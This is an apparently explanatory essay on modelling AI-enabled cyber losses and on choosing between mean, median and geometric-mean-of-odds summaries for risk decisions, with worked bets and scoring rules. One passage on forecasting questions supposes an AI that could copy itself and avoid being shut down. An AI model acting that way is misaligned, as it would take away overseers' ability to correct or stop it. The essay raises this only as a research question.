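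They measure the effect of AI by comparing means instead, and find that current AI raises the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor accounts for most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor.

In almost every scenario, the distribution of losses also gets wider as AI improves. For the ransomware scenario, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles grows from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. But the ratio between them falls from about 200 to about 100, because the 5th percentile more than triples while the 95th rises by two thirds. The simulated experts' estimates therefore become less precise in dollars but more precise in order of magnitude.

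According to the paper's own test, all four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty. The published ranges for the ransomware scenario are roughly consistent with this. If the factors are treated as independent lognormals, the probability of success accounts for about 44% of the variance in the logarithm of the loss at the current level, the number of groups for 27%, attempts for 16% and recovery cost for 13%. The probability of success can contribute this much despite its upper limit of 100% because a probability of 2% can rise many times over before it nears that limit.

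### Means that depend on rare draws

The paper reports means because it defines risk as expected annual damage, and its error bars show the middle half of the draws. SaferAI's post plots medians for the same ransomware scenario. If the simulated loss at the current level is roughly lognormal, its median is about $120 million and its mean about $450 million, with the top 5% of draws accounting for nearly half of the mean. Moving to saturated capability would multiply the median by about 2.4 but the mean by only 1.7.

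Even this mean may be too low. According to the paper, damage per attack probably has a fat tail, so rare disasters account for much of the average, and experts find it hard to allow for such events when they estimate an average. The paper recommends modelling the tail separately and suggests that decision-makers may prefer the probability of losses above a given amount to an expected loss.

For example, suppose one successful attack in 1,000 spreads beyond its target and costs $1 billion. That adds $1 million to the average damage per attack, which more than doubles the baseline loss. With 128 successes a year, such an attack would happen about once every eight years, so three years of records would have a 68% chance of containing none. Most of the statistics behind the baseline cover only the last two or three years.

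An expected loss has no maximum, so the mean depends on how far the analyst extends the upper tail. A PERT distribution cuts that tail off at a limit inferred from an expert's ordinary range.

### Human and simulated experts

On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounds these differences, and in some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

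The human distribution is also much more lopsided, with more than three quarters of the draws falling below the mean. Its tail gets heavier as AI capability rises, even after adjusting for the larger scale. The simulated experts' risk estimates show no such pattern, and were sometimes lower for an AI that could do harder tasks. The study has only simulated estimates for the other eight scenarios, so it may understate both the expected losses and the uncertainty.

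The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing. Experts far from the group's average should give wider ranges if they recognize that they may be wrong, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts.

In the espionage scenario and in a version of the ransomware scenario that targets large companies, current AI appears to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI tools could hinder an attacker, but their ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges. Removing a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the apparent benefit comes from a difference between the uncertainty ranges people gave and those the language model generated.

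The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, but says the results can still help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first. The two scenarios in which AI seems to help defenders suggest that these comparisons also need caution.

### What incident data can check

The cost of an attack is the easiest input to check. A survey by the security company Sophos put the average recovery cost for companies with 100 to 250 employees at $638,000 in 2025, close to the model's $650,000. Chainalysis and Coveware found that about 30% of victims pay, while Sophos reported 56%, possibly because it asked companies about their worst attack. Extrapolating the model's ransom income to all ransomware criminals gives about $600 million a year, compared with $813 million in payments recorded for 2024. This is a useful check on ransoms, but recovery costs make up about four fifths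 of the modelled loss.

The number of groups is much less certain. The estimate starts from an assumed 700 affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. This is multiplied by the shares that are groups of the right size, attack companies of the right size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws, so the input is itself the output of another multiplicative model. The range of 1 to 40 comes from setting most of these shares low together and then high together. If errors in the shares are independent, that range covers more than 90% of the possibilities.

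Failed attacks leave few records, so the number of attempts is hardest to verify. One of the study's estimates starts from three or four successes per person per year, or about 35 for a group of ten, and divides by a success rate of about 10% to get 350 attempts. But some of the underlying data count victims per affiliate, and the study elsewhere uses "affiliate" for a whole group. On that reading, a group has only a few successes a year. The model's inputs imply 13 successes per group per year. Victim records could settle the number of successes better than either the number of attempts or the probability of success, and the loss depends on those two only through their product.

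When SaferAI published its post, it had not yet tested the models' results against incident data.

### Asking for the total directly

A reader of the post questioned whether multiplying narrow estimates is better than asking experts to estimate the annual loss directly. Very profitable attacks attract more criminals, while heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences. An expert who estimates the total can allow for both, but the models keep defences fixed and treat the factors as independent. The reader also argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total, multiplying their narrow estimates only hides the disagreement.

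SaferAI replied that narrow questions make it more likely that everyone is estimating the same thing, and cited older research in which breaking a question down improved the answers. A single total also wouldn't show which step of an attack to defend. But SaferAI conceded that errors in combining the answers might cancel out the gain from breaking the question down, and said it would like to collect direct estimates of the total as well and use them to correct the model. The comparison is worth making because the two kinds of estimate disagreed substantially in Froolow's survey, where respondents gave both.

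Other researchers have begun to build similar models. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimates how AI could help attackers develop self-spreading programs that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Damage from a worm can reach far beyond its first target, and an average over ordinary ransomware attacks tends to miss such events. GovAI also relied on a small group of experts and describes all its estimates as highly uncertain.

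SaferAI is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It plans to cover loss of control over AI later, but said in the discussion of its post that its approach to that risk is very different and more qualitative.

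## Which summary should guide a decision

For a single bet or decision, the probability to use is the mean of the distribution. Suppose an analyst gives 40% weight to a model in which a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, and 60% weight to a model in which the chance is 45%. The candidate's overall chance is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45%, or 55%, and any other figure would contradict the analyst's beliefs.

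One reader used this argument against Froolow's headline risk of 1.6%. Froolow's simulation gave a 7.6% chance that the risk of catastrophe is above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk, so someone who accepts the distribution cannot put the overall risk at 1.6%. The Future Fund had defined the probabilities in its contest as odds at which it would be willing to bet either way. By that definition, the simulation's estimate was its mean of 9.65%.

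### A bet on two coins

Another of Froolow's critics proposed a bet for which the two averages lead to different choices. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player considers these equally likely. The chance that both coins land heads is therefore either 1% or 49%. The player gains $80 if they do and loses $20 otherwise.

The bet breaks even at a 20% chance of winning. The mean probability of winning is 25%, which gives an expected gain of $5, so the player should accept. The two possible odds of winning are 1/99 and 49/51. Their geometric mean is 0.0985, which corresponds to a probability of 9.0%. (The critic's figure of 9.85% is the odds, not the probability.) A player who used 9.0% would expect to lose about $11 and would refuse.

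The player loses $19 on average if coin B favours tails and gains $29 if it favours heads. These average to a gain of $5, which confirms the result from the mean. A player who instead believed the 9.0% from the geometric mean of odds would take the other side of the bet, expecting to gain $11, and would lose $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds is therefore not just a more cautious choice.

### Scoring rules

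Forecasting tournaments grade probabilities with a scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast r and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's chance q is known, the expected score is q(1 - r)² + (1 - q)r². If q is uncertain and has mean m, averaging over its possible values just replaces q with m:

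expected Brier score = m(1 - r)² + (1 - m)r² = (r - m)² + m(1 - m)

The forecast affects only the term (r - m)², which is smallest when r = m.

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Its expected value is

-m ln(r) - (1 - m) ln(1 - r)

and its slope with respect to r is (r - m) / (r(1 - r)). The slope is negative when r is below m and positive when r is above it, so this score too is lowest at r = m.

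For the two-coin bet, a forecast of 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.188 and an expected logarithmic score of 0.56, compared with 0.213 and 0.67 for a forecast of 9.0%. Froolow suggested in a footnote that a Brier-type bet would favour the geometric mean of odds, but withdrew the suggestion after readers questioned it.

### Combining several people's forecasts

The geometric mean of odds is better supported as a way to combine different people's forecasts. The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla has recommended it as the default, citing work by Ville Satopää and colleagues, who collected answers from 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions about geopolitics. It earned better Brier scores than either the arithmetic mean or the median. One of Sevilla's readers found the same for 847 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, though the difference was small (0.116 against 0.122 for the arithmetic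 mean). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores more than changing the type of average did.

Sevilla also gives a theoretical reason to prefer the geometric mean of odds. If all the forecasters agree on how strongly a new piece of evidence counts, updating their forecasts before combining them gives the same result as updating afterward. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. It also barely changes when a very low forecast gets even lower. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it stays there if the second expert says 0.01% instead. The geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%, which Sevilla considers appropriate when the second expert has inside knowledge.

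Under the logarithmic score, the geometric mean of odds also guarantees the same improvement over the forecasters' average score whether or not the event happens. If two forecasters say 1% and 49%, that improvement is 0.25. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities beats their average score by 1.27 if the event happens, but by only 0.05 if it doesn't. The guarantee is useful to someone with no idea which forecaster to believe, but it doesn't make the geometric mean of odds a fair betting probability.

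Toby Ord, who co-wrote "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", objected that Sevilla's default can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one option is worth 10 for certain, another is worth 500 with probability p, and two experts put p at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 under the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, but only about 5 under the geometric mean of odds, which is less than the certain 10. If the second expert says one in a billion instead, a decision-maker using the geometric mean of odds would reject the gamble even if the prize were 1,000 times larger. Ord finds that absurd, because the expert who said 10% may well be right.

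*Average probabilities, not log odds* also objects that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two, the geometric mean of odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked the experts about the others.

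Much of this dispute comes from confusing averaging over possible worlds with combining opinions. When an analyst assigns weights to a list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, the arithmetic mean is the only consistent answer. Opinions are evidence, and what they imply together depends on what each person knows. The best answer can even lie outside the range of the forecasts. If two experts start at 50% and each sees independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%, the combined evidence supports 10%.

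Ord gives an extreme case. Three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two look at their own cards, and each gives the third player a 50% chance of winning. This means neither of them holds the king, so the third player is certain to win, even though any average of the two forecasts is 50%.

Readers of *Average probabilities, not log odds* showed that identical sets of forecasts can call for different answers. Suppose nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. Now suppose the same ten forecasts are for the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence. Nine people calculated their answer from the length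 of the sequence, but the tenth is the one to believe, because that person looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

Sevilla accepts that the arithmetic mean is correct for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Froolow described the simulation runs as possible worlds, so the arithmetic mean is the right average for them. The case for the geometric mean of odds applies to forecasts by real people, not to simulation runs.

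### When the whole distribution helps

Froolow preferred the whole distribution to any single average, and compared relying on an average to stocking a shop with 1.97-legged trousers because that is the average number of legs per customer.

For example, suppose a risk is 1% with probability 0.8 and 50% with probability 0.2. A catastrophe would cost 100, and full protection costs 5, so it is worth buying if the risk is above 5%.

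| Summary | Risk | Implied expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.8% | 10.8 | Buy protection |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.5% | 2.5 | Do without |
| Median | 1% | 1 | Do without |

Someone who relied on the median or the geometric mean of odds would go without protection and face an expected loss of 10.8, more than twice what protection costs. Using the mean leads to the better of these two choices, but it doesn't reveal the third option of finding out the true risk first.

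| Policy | Cost if the risk is 1% | Cost if the risk is 50% | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do without protection | 1 | 50 | 10.8 |
| Buy protection | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Find out, then choose | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |

Learning the true risk lowers the expected cost from 5 to 1.8, so the information is worth up to 3.2. No one could calculate that figure from the mean alone. If the risk were known to be 10.8%, there would be nothing to find out. If it were equally likely to be 6% or 15.6%, the mean would again be 10.8%, but finding out which was true would be worth nothing, because information has value only if it might change the decision, and protection is the better choice in both cases.

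Imperfect information is worth less, and sometimes nothing. If a study that identifies the true level of risk correctly 90% of the time gives the low level as its result, the remaining risk is 2.3%, and going without protection makes sense. That study is worth about 2. A study that is right only 70% of the time is worthless here, because even when its result is the low level, the remaining risk is 5.7% and protection is still worth buying.

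These calculations use the mean throughout. The distribution shows what would be worth learning, and averaging over it then gives the expected cost of each policy. Froolow's complaint is best understood as an objection to calculating the mean before considering every available action.

In some decisions the choice of summary makes no difference. If protection cost 0.5 instead of 5, it would be worth buying under all three summaries. Froolow similarly argues that most measures against AI risk that were worth their cost at the higher estimates would still be worth it at 1.6%.

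### Three ways to divide a 10% risk

The critic who proposed the two-coin bet also questioned whether the spread in Froolow's results is useful. In the critic's example, someone chooses an urn at random and draws a ball from it, with a 10% overall chance that the ball is dangerous. Many pairs of urns fit this description. The table shows the three pairs the critic gave and adds the effects of two interventions. One halves the odds of drawing a dangerous ball from whichever urn is chosen, and the other halves the chance of choosing the more dangerous urn.

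| Possible urns | Risk after halving the odds within each urn | Risk after halving the chance of the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1%, equally likely | 5.3% | 9.95% |
| 1% or 19%, equally likely | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% (nine times in ten) or 99.1% (one time in ten) | 9.9% | 5.05% |

With the last pair of urns, making the draw safer achieves almost nothing, because one urn is already safe and the other is nearly hopeless. Influencing the choice of urn would halve the risk, but someone who saw only that distribution might decide that the risk is not worth working on. The critic therefore recommends dividing the possibilities according to something the decision-maker cannot change, estimating what an intervention would achieve in each case, and averaging the results.

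Froolow's survey does not show which kind of division its spread represents. Suppose a quarter of experts are almost certain that aligned AI will not be much harder to build than misaligned AI, and the rest are almost certain that it will. The difference in difficulty might be a fixed fact about the technology that little can be done about, or it might depend on who can build advanced AI. Alignment could be easy for a few well-funded companies and nearly impossible for thousands of small developers with no safety staff. A policy that limited who could build such systems would then change the probability itself. A high chance of being in a low-risk world therefore doesn't show that prevention has little value.

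### Measuring the value of information about AI risk

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute examined how much the evidence available by 2030 could change people's estimates of AI risk. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

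Participants also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that answering one of the best questions would narrow the gap between the groups by about 5% on average, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. At least half of each group had a question that was at least 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The institute points out that a decisive question is unlikely to exist when people disagree a lot, because if it did, they would probably disagree less already.

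In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters, and turned the interviews into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Of 13 new questions compared with ten popular ones from forecasting websites, nine were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

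Even the best question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths without an effective response, scored only 6.3% of the maximum possible value. The best of the popular questions, about success in aligning highly capable AI, scored 0.28%. McCaslin and colleagues calculated each person's score before averaging, because the average change in a group's estimates can give a quite different impression of a question's value.

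Both studies use "value of information" in a different sense from the 3.2 in the worked example. McCaslin and colleagues measure how much an answer would change a forecaster's belief, on average, whether or not anyone would act differently. The study that was right 70% of the time would change the estimated risk from 10.8% to either 5.7% or 19%. It would be informative by their measure, but worth nothing to someone deciding whether to pay 5 for protection. To value the answers for a government or a funder, an analyst would also have to specify the available policies and their costs.

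People's reactions to new information can complicate the measure further. The experts in the second study thought extinction more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had deprived many people in some country of money, votes or freedom of movement. A reader expected such a warning to prompt better safeguards, which might lower the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. It added that the worried participants in the earlier study had expected some disasters, such as AI killing large numbers of people, to lower the long-term risk.

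### Reasons not to act on the mean alone

Some people reject the mean because they prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, a preference called ambiguity aversion. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or black. No single probability explains this, because red and black cannot both have less than a 50% chance in the second urn.

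Defenders of this preference argue that not knowing which possibility is true is different from thinking both equally likely. In the two-coin bet, the 25% depends on giving the two versions of coin B equal weight. The bet is worth taking only if the favourable version gets at least 40% of the weight. Someone with no reason to choose 50% over 30% may think that they would be claiming knowledge they lack if they gave a single number.

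Imprecise probabilities represent this situation with a range. If the favourable version of coin B has a weight between 20% and 80%, the chance of winning is between 10.6% and 39.4%. That range includes the break-even point of 20%, so some theories permit either choice. Under a stricter rule, the player would judge each option by its worst expected result and refuse the bet.

The worst-case rule can lead a player to turn down a certain profit. Suppose someone offers the same player a second bet on the same tosses, which loses $70 if both coins land heads and gains $30 otherwise. The first bet loses $9.40 on average if the chance of two heads is 10.6%, and the second loses the same amount if the chance is 39.4%, so the player refuses both. Yet taking both would earn $10 however the coins landed. A player who knew about both offers could judge them together and accept, but one who received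 them separately would refuse each. Someone who used the mean would accept each bet, because each has an expected gain of $5.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests that ambiguity aversion makes sense because other people can exploit uncertainty. Whoever offers the two-coin bet may know that coin B favours tails. In that case the offer is evidence, and the player should lower the 25%. This explains some ambiguity aversion without abandoning the mean, but it doesn't explain caution about natural hazards, since nobody chooses those to profit from someone's mistake.

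A different objection accepts the mean as the probability but rejects expected value as the guide to action. In risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, people may care more about bad outcomes than their probabilities alone would justify. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome - worst outcome)

where p is the probability of the best outcome and r is a function that reflects the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the two-coin bet is worth -20 + 0.0625 × 100, or a loss of $13.75. The player refuses it even while agreeing that the chance of winning is 25%.

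In the protection example, the rules differ widely on the most that protection is worth:

| Rule | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|
| Median | 1 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.5 |
| Mean | 10.8 |
| Risk-weighted utility, with r(p) = p² | 20.4 |
| Worst case | 50 |

Ambiguity aversion and risk-weighted utility therefore justify spending more on protection than the mean does, while the median and the geometric mean of odds justify spending less. Caution is therefore not a reason to replace the mean with the lower figure of 1.6%. The US nuclear regulator, for example, compares the mean with its thresholds but also requires safety margins regardless of the calculated risk.

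Caution doesn't always favour intervention, because protective measures can also have uncertain effects. Froolow gives the example of a world that slows AI research and then suffers a pandemic that AI could have helped to cure. Under the worst-case rule, the recommended choice therefore depends on which disasters the analyst includes.

### What recent AI risk estimates report

Recent estimates of AI risk do not all use the same summary. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the median for each of its two groups, 20% and 0.12%. Someone who thinks one group is right, and gives each an equal chance, should put the risk at about 10%, the mean of the two figures. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. The medians do not show whether a few participants in either group gave much higher figures, which would raise that group's mean.

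In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He compared their answers with the answers 1,321 AI researchers gave to the same question, and reports the median and the mean.

| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
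| AI models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% |

The models' median estimate of the risk is twice the researchers' median, but their mean is lower than the researchers' mean. Switching between the median and the mean barely changes the models' figure because their answers are close together. That agreement is weak evidence about the risk, since the models were probably trained on many of the same texts. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations.

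Kauk asked each model for its "best estimate" and a 90% interval around it, but did not specify whether the estimate should be a mean or a median. The top of the interval was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium setting, while the estimate hardly changed. A longer upper tail would normally raise a mean, so the models' estimates may be closer to medians or most likely values. If so, using them as betting probabilities would understate the risk that the models' intervals imply.
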